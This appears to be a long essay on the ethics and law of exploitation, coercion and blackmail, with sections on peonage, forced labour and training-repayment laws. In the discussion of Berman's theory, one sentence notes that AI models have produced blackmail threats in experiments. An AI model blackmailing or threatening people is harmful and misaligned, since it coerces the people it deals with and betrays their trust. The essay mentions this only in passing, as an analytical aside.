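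One response is to widen the idea of injustice. Robert Goodin argues that we have a duty to protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. If that is a duty of justice, failing to help the woman would be an injustice. But the rescuer's demand would then be coercive on Wertheimer's account, and the more rescues we regard as duties, the more of these cases count as coercion.

Another response is to accept that the rescuer does not exploit a careless shipowner. Shipowners who could count on a cheap tow would have less reason to buy good anchors, and the tugs would bear part of the cost of the owners' carelessness. Serena Olsaretti's work suggests a compromise by separating whether someone is responsible for her situation from how much it may fairly cost her. A careless shipowner could then owe more than an unlucky one, but not the whole value of the ship.

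On Steiner's account, the tug master is not a coercer, whatever price he charges. If he cut the cable himself, however, he would be like Anderson's rescuer who digs the hole and pushes someone in. What he did before the bargain would turn the exploitation into coercion.

### Excessive gain and failure of respect

Many people will think that the ship's plight matters, whatever caused it, and that the price matters too. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) show why combining the two is appealing. In one of their cases, a man selling water in the desert uses his advantage to get the most that a thirsty walker will pay. In another, a desert café charges roughly what customers elsewhere pay. On Allen Wood's theory, exploitation is using someone's vulnerability, so both sellers are exploiters, which seems wrong for the café. Malmqvist and Szigeti also find a theory based on fairness alone incomplete.

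Mikhail Valdman argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) that we have a moral obligation not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse. The captain of a sinking ship can't reasonably refuse a tow, so a fee far above the tug's costs wrongs him, whether a gale, a cut cable or bad seamanship endangered his ship. On Valdman's account, a seller who charges a collector an absurd price for a painting does not wrongfully exploit him, because the collector could reasonably have refused.

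Valdman doesn't say how weak the victim's alternatives have to be in money or welfare. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) is about what kind of vulnerability exploitation requires. A rich man might sell another rich man a yacht he was free to keep, for an unfairly low price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the price as unfair, but less troubling than an unfair deal between a rich person and a poor one. Valdman would have to say either that the seller couldn't reasonably refuse or that this is some other kind of unfairness. He also needs a standard for excessive prices. Equal division would set the limit far too high for rescues, but Wertheimer's market price could work.

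Valdman's account brings exploitation closer to coercion than Wertheimer's does, because the victim of either has no acceptable alternative. But Valdman denies that rules against coercion, or duties of rescue, can fully explain why exploitation is wrong. He thinks the rescuer's demand is wrong only when it is excessive, whereas a threat to ram the ship is wrong even if the fee is trivial.

Ruth Sample is more concerned with the attitude one party to a bargain shows the other. She thinks we owe people respect for their value as human beings, and that we fail to show it if we neglect what they need for their wellbeing, take advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or treat as merchandise something about them that nobody should buy or sell. An exploiter sees an unmet need as a chance to make money, as a tug master does if he looks at drowning sailors and thinks first of his fee.

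Sample's theory applies less well to the price. Once the tug has towed the ship to safety, the sailors' most urgent need is met, and a shipping company may be able to pay £1,000 without hardship. The fee would be more clearly exploitative under Sample's theory if the sailors had to pay it from their savings and were left destitute. Need is also an awkward measure of fair prices in general. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and it is unclear how many days of a fruit seller's living costs should go into the price of an apple.

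On Sample's theory, coercion and exploitation can have a common source, because a threat and an extortionate fee can both show disrespect. This doesn't show that they differ only in degree, since threatening someone and neglecting her needs are different ways of failing to respect her. Neglect becomes coercion only if the need creates a duty to help and the other party uses the threat of breaking that duty.

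### Power over the person who pays

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is a form of domination. On his account, one person dominates another by getting her to treat his power over her as a reason to do what he wants, and exploits her when he does this to enrich himself. The captain pays because the tug master controls the only rope, and the tug master uses that control to make money. Vrousalis doesn't think the terms also have to be unfair for this to count as exploitation.

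Richard Arneson objects that we often use other people's weaknesses for gain without wronging them. A sandwich seller who charges a fair price profits from his customers' hunger but does nothing wrong. A defender of Vrousalis could reply that a customer who can walk to the next shop is barely in the seller's power. But that reply doesn't apply to a lone tug that charges £100 for a difficult tow. The ship's captain is as much in the tug master's power as he would be if the price were £1,000, and he pays for the same reason. Most of us would thank a master who charged £100, which suggests that exploitation also requires unfairness.

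Of the accounts in this section, this one most easily lets exploitation shade into coercion. A robbery victim also acts because of someone else's power over her, and the robber also uses that power for profit. Gilabert's *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* similarly defines the exploitation of workers as using greater power to get more benefit from them than they ought to give, "sometimes even in making other less powerful than you". By this definition, both of Anderson's rescuers could be exploiters, but the one who dug the hole also made the other person less powerful.

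Structural accounts of exploitation extend beyond a single deal to the system behind it. For Maeve McKeown, exploitation is structural when social systems limit a disadvantaged group's options in ways that benefit a more powerful group. Shipowners caught in a gale are not obviously a disadvantaged group. There would be more to criticise if the harbour authority licensed only one towing company, which then used its monopoly to charge £1,000 every time.

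John Roemer, who reworked Marx's theory of exploitation in terms of property, uses a withdrawal test. Roughly, if a group would be better off leaving with its fair share of society's assets, and the group left behind would be worse off, then the group left behind exploits it. Ships benefit from having tugs nearby, so the tug does not appear to exploit them by this test. Roemer also requires the exploiting group to dominate the other, partly because of cases like one that Jon Elster invented. In Elster's case, a puritan group works hard only because it enjoys looking down on its lazy neighbours, who work little because the puritans' way of life repels them. The lazy group would be better off alone and the puritans would be worse off, but the two groups never trade, and it would be strange to call the puritans exploiters. Critics find the domination condition ad hoc, and Roemer admitted that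 he lacked a clear account of domination.

In a structural account, coercion and exploitation can occur at different levels. A government might use force to keep rival tugs out of the harbour, while the licensed tug threatens no one and charges what its monopoly allows. The force that maintains the monopoly is coercive, but it doesn't follow that each tow is coercive too.

### Can a costly rescue be worse than no rescue?

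Anyone who condemns the £1,000 fee has to explain how the tug master could do wrong by helping if he would have done nothing wrong by staying away. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) identifies this as the main reason why voluntary, mutually beneficial deals are so hard for theories of exploitation. Wertheimer named the underlying principle the *nonworseness claim*, though he rejected it himself. Applied to the tug, the argument runs as follows:

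1. The tug master may stay in the harbour and deal with nobody.
2. If he tows the ship for £1,000, both sides consent, both are better off than if he had stayed in the harbour, and nobody else is worse off.
3. A deal that meets those conditions cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. So towing the ship for £1,000 cannot be morally worse than staying in the harbour.
5. Since it is permissible to stay in the harbour, it is permissible to tow the ship for £1,000.

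Critics of people who charge high prices after a disaster face the same argument. A trader who drives generators to a flooded town and sells them at double the usual price gets far more blame than the thousands who stay at home, although he does more for the victims. We could respond by blaming him less or the others more.

Ferguson points out that "not worse" doesn't mean "permissible", because one act can be better than another and still be wrong. To produce a contradiction, he restates the claim as the principle that consent and mutual benefit are enough to make a deal permissible. We then have to give up either this principle or the belief that some consensual, mutually beneficial deals are wrong. Ferguson thinks the principle is the obvious one to reject.

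Defenders of the nonworseness claim usually present it as acceptable on any moral theory. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* challenges this and argues that the claim's intuitive appeal depends on several errors. The claim does seem hard to keep neutral, because the third step depends only on whether people consent and gain. Someone who thinks unfairness is wrong in itself has no reason to accept that step.

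**A duty to rescue.** We can reject the first step when lives are at stake and the tow is safe. The tug master must then save the sailors, so he can't justify his fee by comparing it with doing nothing. This duty also makes his demand coercive. But the reply doesn't work for every rescue, because few people would say that he must risk his life for a cargo of coal after the crew has escaped.

Suppose the sea is so rough that the tug master has no duty to go out. He goes anyway and reaches two sailors clinging to the same rope. He could pull up both as easily as one, but he pulls up one and leaves the other. The first sailor is better off than if the master had stayed ashore, and the second is no worse off, but what the master did is plainly wrong. Being free to help nobody doesn't make him free to help in any way he likes. In the same way, he may be free to refuse all tows and still have a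 conditional duty to charge a fair price if he offers one.

The analogy is imperfect, because saving the second sailor requires no extra sacrifice, while charging £200 instead of £1,000 costs the tug master £800. But he would still make money at £200, and the duty would no longer apply if a fair price left him worse off than if he had stayed in the harbour. If the shipowner has a claim to a fair price, the tug master can't satisfy it by being generous to someone else, even if he would do more good by charging a rich shipowner £1,000 and giving £800 to the poor.

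Conditional duties have the awkward consequence that a tug master who refuses to work for less than £1,000 can avoid wronging anyone by staying in the harbour while the ship sinks. It seems better to say that he ought to go out and charge a fair price. If he won't, we can hope that he goes out and charges £1,000, and still think that he wrongs the shipowner by doing so. This reply is the most convincing because it covers rescues that nobody has a duty to attempt and explains what is wrong with the fee without treating it as a threat.

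A recent article, *Exploitation's grounding problem*, questions the second step in a different way. It accepts that an unfair division is normally wrong, but argues that morally valid consent overrides that wrong, so wrongful exploitation requires invalid consent. If the captain's desperation invalidates his consent, that consent can't justify the deal. Exploitation and coercion would then both involve invalid consent, which would weaken the case for treating their effects on consent as different in kind. But the captain is just as desperate when a tug offers to help for £100. If desperation invalidates his consent, the £100 tow also lacks valid consent, and we need some other reason to think it permissible, perhaps like the one that allows a doctor to treat an unconscious patient.

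Even if the fee is wrong, the law shouldn't necessarily forbid the deal. Wood warns that preventing exploitation can leave vulnerable people worse off than the exploitation would. The salvage rule avoids this by keeping the agreement to tow and changing the price. It works because the rescuer has a monopoly. Even if he knows that no court will award him £1,000, he still does better by towing for a fair fee than by doing nothing. In a highly competitive market, sellers would have no excess profit to give up, so a lower legal price could make them withdraw.

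Cutting the price may not fully remedy the exploitation. Malmqvist and Szigeti argue in *Exploitation and Remedial Duties* that redistributing an exploiter's gain is not enough. Returning £800 should be enough if the only wrong was charging £1,000 for a £200 tow. But the tug master would owe the sailors something more than money if he also failed to respect them or used his power over them to enrich himself.

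## Blackmail: threatening what one has a right to do

A blackmailer, like the tug master, names a price that the other party can refuse to pay. Suppose Beth learns that Henry, an acquaintance, is having an affair. She may lawfully tell his wife, and she may lawfully ask him for $10,000, but she commits a crime if she threatens to tell his wife unless he pays. *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, by Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, reports that every American jurisdiction has some kind of blackmail offence. Legal theorists call it a paradox that combining these two lawful acts is a crime.

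Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, describes the rule that blackmail seems to break. Threatening to do something is ordinarily permissible if doing it is permissible, and wrong if doing it is wrong. He also separates a legal puzzle from a moral one. Telling a man's colleagues that he is gay is lawful, but most people would think it wrong, so we only need to explain why the law punishes the threat and not the disclosure. Many people think it is morally permissible to tell a wife about her husband's affair, so in Beth's case we also need to explain how it can be wrong to threaten something that it isn't wrong to do. The "inheritance" view of coercion, on which a threat is wrong because the threatened act is, seems unable to explain this.

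A further puzzle is that it matters who speaks first. If Henry realises that Beth saw him and offers her $10,000 to keep quiet, she can usually accept it lawfully. The money and the silence are the same, and his wife is equally in the dark. (There are exceptions. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, makes it a misdemeanour to take money for not reporting a suspected crime.)

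### What Henry gets for his money

Suppose that Henry would lose $50,000 if his wife found out, and that Beth would lose $100 in time and trouble by telling her and gain nothing.

| Outcome | Henry | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Beth never learns of the affair | 0 | 0 |
| Henry pays for her silence | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Henry refuses and Beth tells his wife | −$50,000 | −$100 |

If Beth means what she says, paying leaves Henry $40,000 better off than refusing, but $10,000 worse off than if she had never appeared. As with Alice's threat to destroy Bob's money, their only joint gain from a deal is that Beth doesn't carry out her threat.

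By contrast, the captain of the sinking ship is better off than if the tug had never existed, even at £1,000. This comparison alone cannot separate blackmail from a hard bargain. The hot-dog vendor who accepts $160 a day to stay off the beach also leaves his rival worse off than if the vendor had never gone into business, yet he is only agreeing not to compete.

### Bargaining with someone else's chips

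James Lindgren argued in 1984 that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer uses leverage that belongs to someone else. Henry's wife has an interest in knowing about the affair, and Beth sells that interest for her own profit. A driver who says "pay for my car or I will sue" isn't a blackmailer, because he is bargaining with his own claim. Prosecutors who offer a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea use the public's leverage, but they are supposed to use it for the public's benefit.

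This account describes many cases well. But in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, Hardin objects that Lindgren assumes, without deriving it from any moral theory, that using another person's chips is immoral. If the chip belongs to Henry's wife, it is also unclear why Beth may waste it by keeping quiet for nothing. And some blackmailers use only their own chips. In Berman's example, Nazis exploit their own right to march by threatening to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them to stay away.

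Lindgren's theory also does not easily explain the case in which Henry speaks first, since Beth still profits by suppressing his wife's interest. And it makes his wife the main victim, although Beth threatens Henry.

### Unproductive exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished blackmail from ordinary trade by calling it an unproductive exchange. Such an exchange leaves the buyer no better off than he would be if he had nothing to do with the seller. When the seller only refrains from doing something, the exchange is unproductive only if she also planned to do it solely to sell her restraint. Paying a neighbour not to put up a building is productive if the neighbour wants the building, but unproductive if he drew up the plans only to be paid for dropping them.

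Beth's offer fits this definition if she has no independent wish to tell Henry's wife. But the definition also covers some harmless deals. Someone who buys four boxes of cookies from a colleague's daughter only to avoid looking mean might prefer that the colleague had never mentioned them. The definition may also miss some blackmail. Suppose a man's former mistress is about to tell his wife everything, but instead sells his letters to professional blackmailers, who sell them to him. He may be better off than if the blackmailers hadn't existed.

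Berman suspects that readers have misunderstood Nozick's purpose. Nozick introduced the idea while discussing how much compensation the state owes people when it forbids them to do something risky. For unproductive exchanges, he thought it owed them only enough to leave them no worse off. By that rule, Beth could charge only for what she loses by staying silent, which is nothing. This would show that her price is too high, but not why asking for it should be a crime.

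### Digging up dirt and burying it again

Economists usually approve of voluntary deals, so blackmail is a particular puzzle for them. Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman, whose argument Ronald Coase endorsed, describe blackmail that begins with a search for secrets as an industry "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it". Before she knows the secret, a blackmailer might spend $200 on research to find something her victim will pay $300 to suppress. She gains $100 and he loses $300, so together they are $200 worse off, and the secret stays hidden.

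But Beth may have seen Henry by accident, having spent nothing. Steven Shavell replies that people would still take excessive precautions, or give up innocent but embarrassing activities, if anyone who came across a secret could charge for it. This reply is less persuasive when society would like to discourage the activity. William Landes and Richard Posner considered whether blackmailing criminals could be a useful form of private law enforcement, since a thief who has to pay a blackmailer profits less from theft. But such blackmail could also encourage people to fabricate evidence or lure others into crime, and its overall effect is uncertain.

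Even if blackmail is wasteful, prison may not be the cheapest way to discourage it. Joseph Isenbergh suggests that courts could refuse to enforce most agreements to keep secrets. Henry would then have little reason to trust Beth's promise, and would pay less for it. A criminal ban might make the promise more valuable, because Henry could report Beth once she had made her demand, which would give her a reason to keep quiet.

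The economic argument does offer an explanation of why it matters who speaks first. If Beth can't approach Henry, she has to hope that he finds out what she knows and makes an offer, so she has much less reason to investigate him. But this is an argument about incentives. If discovering secrets took no time or money, the waste would disappear, but Henry would still have the same complaint against her.

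### Katz and Berman on bad faith

Joel Feinberg accepted the reasoning behind the paradox. He thought the law should punish a blackmailer only if it imposes, or ought to impose, a duty to reveal the secret or to keep it. Someone who witnesses a crime has a civic duty to report it, so he may not sell his silence. But Feinberg thought Beth has no duty either way, and concluded that her proposal should be legal.

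Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, argues that blackmail is a form of theft. In one of his examples, a burglar threatens to beat a man called Bartleby unless he reveals the combination of his safe. Bartleby prefers the beating, and gets it. A second burglar makes the same threat but happens to find the combination, and empties the safe while Bartleby begs to be beaten instead. Katz thinks the first burglar deserves the heavier punishment, although Bartleby would rather have been his victim. In Katz's view, the seriousness of a wrong depends on what the wrongdoer does, not on what the victim prefers. In the same way, the fact that Henry, a blackmail victim, would rather pay than have his wife told doesn't make taking his money the lesser wrong.

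This works only if there is something wrong with the disclosure Beth threatens. Lindgren complained that Katz had assumed the paradox away, since a blackmailer often threatens something he has a moral right to do. Katz would reply that Beth has a right to inform Henry's wife for good reasons, but that doing so to punish Henry for not paying is spiteful and at least mildly wrong.

Berman's "evidentiary theory" develops this idea. On his account, whether it is wrong to harm someone can depend on what the person doing it believes. The argument has four steps:

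1. Beth knows that telling Henry's wife will hurt him, so she has to consider seriously whether she should.
2. If she thinks she shouldn't, or hasn't considered it, she is threatening to harm him without believing that she is justified. If she thinks she should, she is offering to do wrong by keeping quiet.
3. Deciding that his wife ought to know would take careful thought about her interests, the children's and Henry's. People rarely go to that trouble unless they intend to act on their conclusion, and Beth is willing to drop the matter for $10,000.
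4. Her proposal is therefore evidence that she doesn't believe the disclosure is justified. For her to tell his wife would be wrong, and so is her threat to do it.

The theory resolves the moral puzzle by distinguishing a type of act from particular instances of it. A friend who tells Henry's wife out of concern for her does nothing wrong, but Beth would act wrongly if she said the same words after Henry refused to pay. The theory can also explain why it matters who speaks first. If Henry makes the offer, Beth hasn't threatened him, so she doesn't coerce him, though she may wrong his wife by accepting.

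However, the evidence can mislead. In one of Berman's cases, the wife's friend believes the wife has a right to know, but needs money for a child's emergency operation. The friend tries to blackmail the husband, fails, and tells the wife with some relief. Berman accepts that the disclosure isn't wrong, so it follows that the friend didn't coerce the husband, although he faced the same demand as Henry and had the same reason to pay. The theory is more convincing about the blackmailer's faults than about what she does to her victim. A test based on beliefs and motives is also awkward to apply to the AI models that have produced blackmail threats in experiments.

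Berman's account also implies that blackmail is sometimes a wrong other than coercion. When someone threatens to report a murderer unless he pays, the report would be justified. In that case, the wrong is the offer to stay silent, and the murderer is not a victim of coercion.

Others think the motive for inflicting the harm matters most. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, argues that the central case of blackmail is neither puzzling nor paradoxical. According to Berman, she relies on the idea that good side effects don't excuse someone whose direct aim is to do harm. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, finds a similar intuition behind the law, but thinks it misapplies the role of motive and that some cases remain truly paradoxical. If a disclosure is the lesser evil, it is not obvious that a bad motive should make it a crime.

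### The libertarian denial

Some libertarians accept the paradox and conclude that blackmail should be legal. Murray Rothbard described it in 1962 as payment for the service of not publicising information. Walter Block has defended this position in nearly twenty papers. He argues that the state may punish only violence against people or their property, and that blackmail involves none. He compares the blackmailer to a baker, who also gives customers something for their money in a voluntary trade.

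Berman concedes that legalisation follows from Block's premise, but points out that most theorists of criminal law reject that premise. He also rejects the comparison with a baker, because the baker is morally entitled to keep his bread if the customer doesn't pay, whereas many blackmailers threaten to do something that would wrong their victims. In any case, Block's argument concerns what the state may punish, so even if he is right, Beth may still wrong Henry.

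### What do other people think blackmail is?

Most of these theorists appeal to intuitions they expect readers to share, and Robinson and colleagues tested whether people do share them. They paid 129 people to read eleven short stories in which a man called Brian threatens a man called Victor. The participants first answered questions about how they understood each story, such as whether Brian's main reason for carrying out his threat would be wrongful. They then rated, from −3 to +3, whether Brian deserved any criminal liability.

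The stories were designed so that the theories would give different verdicts. One of the theories was George Fletcher's, that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer can return with further demands and so gains lasting power over the victim. These are the predictions for five of the stories, with "yes" meaning that Brian should be liable:

| Brian's proposal | Berman | Katz | Feinberg | Fletcher | Lindgren |
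|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $10,000 or I reveal that your famous cupcakes come from a cheap mix | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw your police application or I expose your cheating in the exam | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay the $4,000 my research cost or I publish your biography | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay $1 or I report that you killed a man | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay the bank's penalty or I foreclose (Brian wants Victor's wife to leave him) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

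Two of the other stories served as checks. In one, Brian demands $1,000 for not reporting a killing, and in the other he threatens to sue for the $1,000 it will cost to repair his car. The researchers excluded 35 people who didn't call the first case criminal or did call the second criminal, which left 94. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people agree with Block, since anyone who thought blackmail should never be a crime would have failed the first check. The researchers defend the exclusions by noting that those people's other answers looked largely arbitrary.

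The results favoured the bad-faith theories. Robinson (2013), in *Testing Competing Theories*, reports that lay people think of blackmail as a wrong to the person threatened, not to a third party or society. They seem to regard it as a kind of extortion because of the blackmailer's bad faith or improper motives. This supports Berman and Katz against Lindgren. The participants also favoured liability when Brian demanded only $1, as Berman's theory predicts. Katz's and Fletcher's theories do not predict this, because both require a substantial demand. The participants had no clear view about the biographer. Their judgements conflicted with much existing legislation.

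The participants answered questions about Brian's motives before they judged his liability, which might have made them think more about motives, although the researchers found in pilot tests that the order made no difference. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25. Even a larger sample wouldn't show which theory is true, and Hardin warns against resting a moral argument on intuitions about particular cases without a principle to support them. But the results are some evidence against the claim that "we" all see blackmail as a crime against the deceived wife.

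### Extortion and trade relative to a default

Stuart Armstrong and Vladimir Nesov, who have written on decision theory, approach the problem without asking about anyone's rights. On their view, extortion and trade have the same structure, in which one party says what it will do if the other complies and what it will do otherwise. The two differ only relative to a *default*, the outcome we use as a starting point. Beth is selling Henry something if the default is that his wife finds out, and extorting money from him if the default is that she doesn't.

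This is the problem of the baseline again, but one possible default can be applied without a moral theory. It is what the other party would do if it expected no response. Someone who expected Henry to ignore every demand would have no reason to spend $100 on exposing him. A bookseller who expected a customer never to pay would still keep the book, since he could sell it to somebody else. This default therefore picks out proposals that nobody would bother to make to a person known to ignore them, and it gives potential victims a reason to become known for ignoring them.

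| Proposal | What the proposer would do if he or she expected no response | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Beth asks for $10,000 to keep quiet | Keep quiet | Extortion |
| A vendor asks for $160 to stay off the beach | Sell hot dogs on the beach | Trade |
| A biographer asks for $4,000 not to publish | Publish | Trade |
| An owner tells his slave to do a task or face his usual beating | Beat him | Trade |
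| A man clearing his garage asks a collector for $100 for an old lawnmower | Give him the lawnmower | Extortion |

The first three results seem right, but the last two do not. The slave owner's threat counts as trade under this test, just as it counted as an offer under the normal baseline. The lawnmower case is Berman's counterexample to a similar test by Scott Altman, who asks what someone would have done if he had been unable to make the proposal. The man would have given the mower away if the law had prevented him from selling it, but he surely does nothing wrong by asking for money.

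The test gives an unclear result for the tug master because "no response" could mean two things. If he expected the captain to refuse every deal, he would stay in the harbour, so his demand for £1,000 would count as trade. But if he expected the captain to ignore the demand and still pay £200 for a tow, he might go out for £200. His refusal to go for less than £1,000 then looks like extortion relative to that cheaper tow. Much hard bargaining consists of pretending that one will walk away from a deal one would accept.

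### Blackmail and hard bargaining

In Jeffrie Murphy's example of a hard bargain, a man's son is dying of leukaemia and would love a baseball signed by Babe Ruth. The only person with one for sale knows that the father has only $6,000, and asks for all of it. Murphy thinks that this, like blackmail, is wrong because it takes unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. He thinks the law should treat the two differently only for practical reasons. Legal blackmail would encourage people to invade one another's privacy, and it would be hard to draw an enforceable line between fair and unfair sales.

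If Murphy is right, blackmail and hard bargaining might differ only in degree. Berman replies that the owner of the baseball is presumably free to sell it at a fair price. If the analogy holds, a blackmailer should also be free to sell her silence at a fair price, which few people would accept. Berman concludes that the owner might exploit the father but doesn't coerce him, because keeping a baseball isn't wrong. Much blackmail is both exploitative and coercive, which would explain why the two look so similar.

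The $1 demand in the experiment appears to support Berman, since hardly anyone would call that price excessive. It isn't decisive, though, because participants may have objected to Brian's offer to conceal a killing. The biographer, by comparison, asks for more money but gives up a book that he has his own reasons to publish, and people were much less sure that he should be liable.

Two features together seem to separate blackmail from a hard bargain better than either does alone. Refusing leaves the victim worse off than if the other party had never come along, and that party has no good reason to carry out the threat apart from the pressure it creates. A vendor who threatens to compete has a good reason to do so, and the owner of the baseball leaves the father no worse off than if they had never met. Beth's threat has both features. Applying the second feature still requires a moral judgement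 about what counts as a good reason, and a slave owner's cruelty does not count as one. The second feature may also be hard to apply to a company that threatens to stop supplying a dependent customer, the kind of threat at issue in the commercial law of lawful-act duress.

Neither feature depends on the price. If Beth asked Henry for $1 instead of $10,000, she would still be threatening to expose him. The father, by contrast, would have little left to complain about if the owner of the baseball charged what a collector would pay.

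## Coercive labour: peonage, bondage and the worker without alternatives

In coercive labour, as in blackmail, the sum at stake can be trivial. In *Bailey v. State of Alabama*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1911, it was $15. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm hand, received this advance from the Riverside Company in December 1907 and signed a contract to work on its land for a year. His wage was $12 a month, of which the company would pay him $10.75 and keep $1.25, which would clear the debt in twelve months. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left without returning the money.

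Alabama punished workers who took an advance intending to defraud their employer. At first, prosecutors had to prove that intention, and the state's highest court held that breaking a labour contract was not in itself a crime. In 1903 the legislature made it *prima facie* evidence of fraud if a worker failed without just cause to do the work or return the money. That was enough to convict unless the defendant rebutted it. Bailey could hardly do so, because Alabama's courts did not let defendants testify about their unstated intentions, and only he and the company's manager had been present when he signed.

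The jury convicted him and fined him $30. If he didn't pay the fine and court costs, he would have to do 136 days of hard labour, 116 of them for the costs. Any labourer who had spent his advance therefore had a strong reason to stay on the farm until he had worked it off, however badly his employer treated him.

The Supreme Court struck down the presumption. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime, and an 1867 statute bans *peonage*, compulsory service in payment of a debt. Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that although the Alabama law claimed to punish fraud, its natural effect was to punish people for not working off what they owed. The state could not have let the company seize Bailey and hold him until he had earned the $15, so it could not use the threat of prison to make him do the work. His agreement to do it made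 no difference, because a worker must be free to break a labour contract, even though he may then owe damages.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, saw only a difference of degree between damages and criminal punishment. He argued that damages also give a worker an unpleasant reason to keep his promise, and if they don't create peonage, neither does a fine, which "simply intensifies the legal motive for doing right". If a fine is acceptable, he reasoned, so is prison for those who don't pay it. He added that labourers would get worse terms if employers could do nothing about broken promises. He thought that physical force by a private employer could create peonage, but that the state's ordinary penalties did not.

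Holmes is right that both penalties put pressure on the worker. But a court can't collect damages from someone who owns nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit would have had little effect on many farm hands. The threat of hard labour did not depend on their having money, and it made the worker's body the security for the loan, which no amount of civil liability does.

It also matters that the state closed off Bailey's alternatives. The company lent him the money, but Alabama made it a crime to leave. A 1901 Alabama law had gone further, punishing workers who left one employer for another without telling the new employer about the first contract. A state court struck that law down too. The federal government argued in Bailey's case that Alabama had aimed the fraud statute at Black farm labourers, but the Supreme Court declined to consider his race. Zatz, in *State Power and the Construction of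 Contractual Freedom*, still counts *Bailey* as a case about race as well as contract and labour. The ruling did not end peonage, which continued in many Southern states for decades, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*.

### What counts as forced labour

The standard international definition comes from the Forced Labour Convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which the person has not offered himself voluntarily (ILO, 1930). Both coercion and the absence of a voluntary offer must be present. The European Labour Authority's *Forced labour* explains that the penalties can be of many kinds and that a voluntary offer requires free and informed consent. The worker must also remain free to leave, so a job taken willingly,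 as Bailey's was, can later become forced labour.

The Global Slavery Index's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* puts the number of people in forced labour on any given day in 2021 at 27.6 million. This is the latest global estimate, which the ILO produced with the anti-slavery group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). No single source of data was reliable enough, so ILO, Walk Free and IOM (2023) combined several, most importantly 68 national household surveys about forced labour, each meant to represent a country's population. The figure is less precise than it looks, because interviewers can easily miss people whose employers keep them locked up at a worksite, and the researchers had to extrapolate to countries without surveys.

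Private employers and other private parties account for 86% of forced labour cases, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*. The summary also reports that workers who lost income in the Covid-19 pandemic went into debt, which led some of them into bondage.

### Debts that work cannot pay

Bailey's debt would have ended after a year, whereas a debt in debt bondage may never end. A 1956 United Nations convention defines debt bondage as pledging one's labour, or that of someone under one's control, as security for a debt, when the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying the debt or when the length and nature of the work have no limits.

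Suppose a brick-kiln owner lends a worker 100 at 2% interest a month. The worker earns 10 a month, and the owner deducts 9 for food and a hut. That leaves 1 to pay 2 of interest, so after a month of work the worker owes 101. The owner can make the debt grow without raising the interest rate, by underpaying for the work or overcharging for the food.

The employer has much more control over the size of the debt here than in Bailey's case. The worker can't buy his way out because the debt grows while he works. If he leaves anyway, the employer may beat him, call the police or make his family work in his place. If the employer would only sue, the worker may be the victim of a fraudulent loan, but he isn't compelled to stay in the way that Bailey was.

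The terms of a loan and the means of enforcing it can vary independently. A worker who owes a fair loan can still be held in peonage if he faces prison for leaving, and a grossly unfair loan need not produce forced labour if the worker is free to quit.

### Paying to leave

Some modern employers charge workers who quit. A *training repayment agreement provision*, or TRAP, requires a worker to repay the cost of training if she leaves within a set period. In a 2022 union survey cited in the California State Assembly's *AB 1697* (2026), nearly 40% of registered nurses who had started their careers in the previous decade had been subject to such terms in programmes for new graduates.

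These charges affect pay even when nobody quits. Suppose a nurse owes her hospital $10,000 if she leaves within two years, and they bargain over her pay under the equal-split formula. If talks fail and she leaves, she is $10,000 worse off than without the charge, and the hospital is $10,000 better off. The gap between their disagreement payoffs therefore shifts by $20,000 in the hospital's favour, and the formula lowers the nurse's payoff by half that amount, $10,000. A nurse with several job offers might have demanded something in return before she signed, but one with no other offer would have had little leverage to do so.

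The case for these contracts resembles Holmes's argument. An employer has little reason to pay for a qualification that its workers can immediately take to a competitor. It may offer more training if it can recover the cost from those who leave, and a repayment term restricts workers less than a ban on working for competitors. The California analysis reports similar arguments from supporters, while opponents say employers are making workers pay for basic on-the-job training and reducing their bargaining power.

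California and New York have both legislated against such charges, but neither ban is in force as of early October 2026:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original law | October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Amendment | September 2026 | February 2026 |
| Start | Contracts made from 1 January 2027 | 19 December 2026 |
| Penalty | Worker can sue for her losses or $5,000, whichever is more | Fine of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation |

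The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 for contracts made from that date. The amendment (GovBuddy, *AB 1697*, 2026) makes the bill's ban inoperative for all of 2026 and ends pending claims based on it. Rosenquist notes in *California's TRAP Reset* that many employers had already changed their contracts, and that it isn't clear which rules apply to a contract signed in 2026 and amended in 2027.

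Sources differ on when New York's act takes effect. Lada and Param (2026), in *New York Amends Trapped at Work Act*, give 13 February 2027, a year after the governor signed the amendment. But under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), the year runs from when the original act became law, so the date in the New York State Senate's *Trapped At Work Act* (2026), 19 December 2026, seems right.

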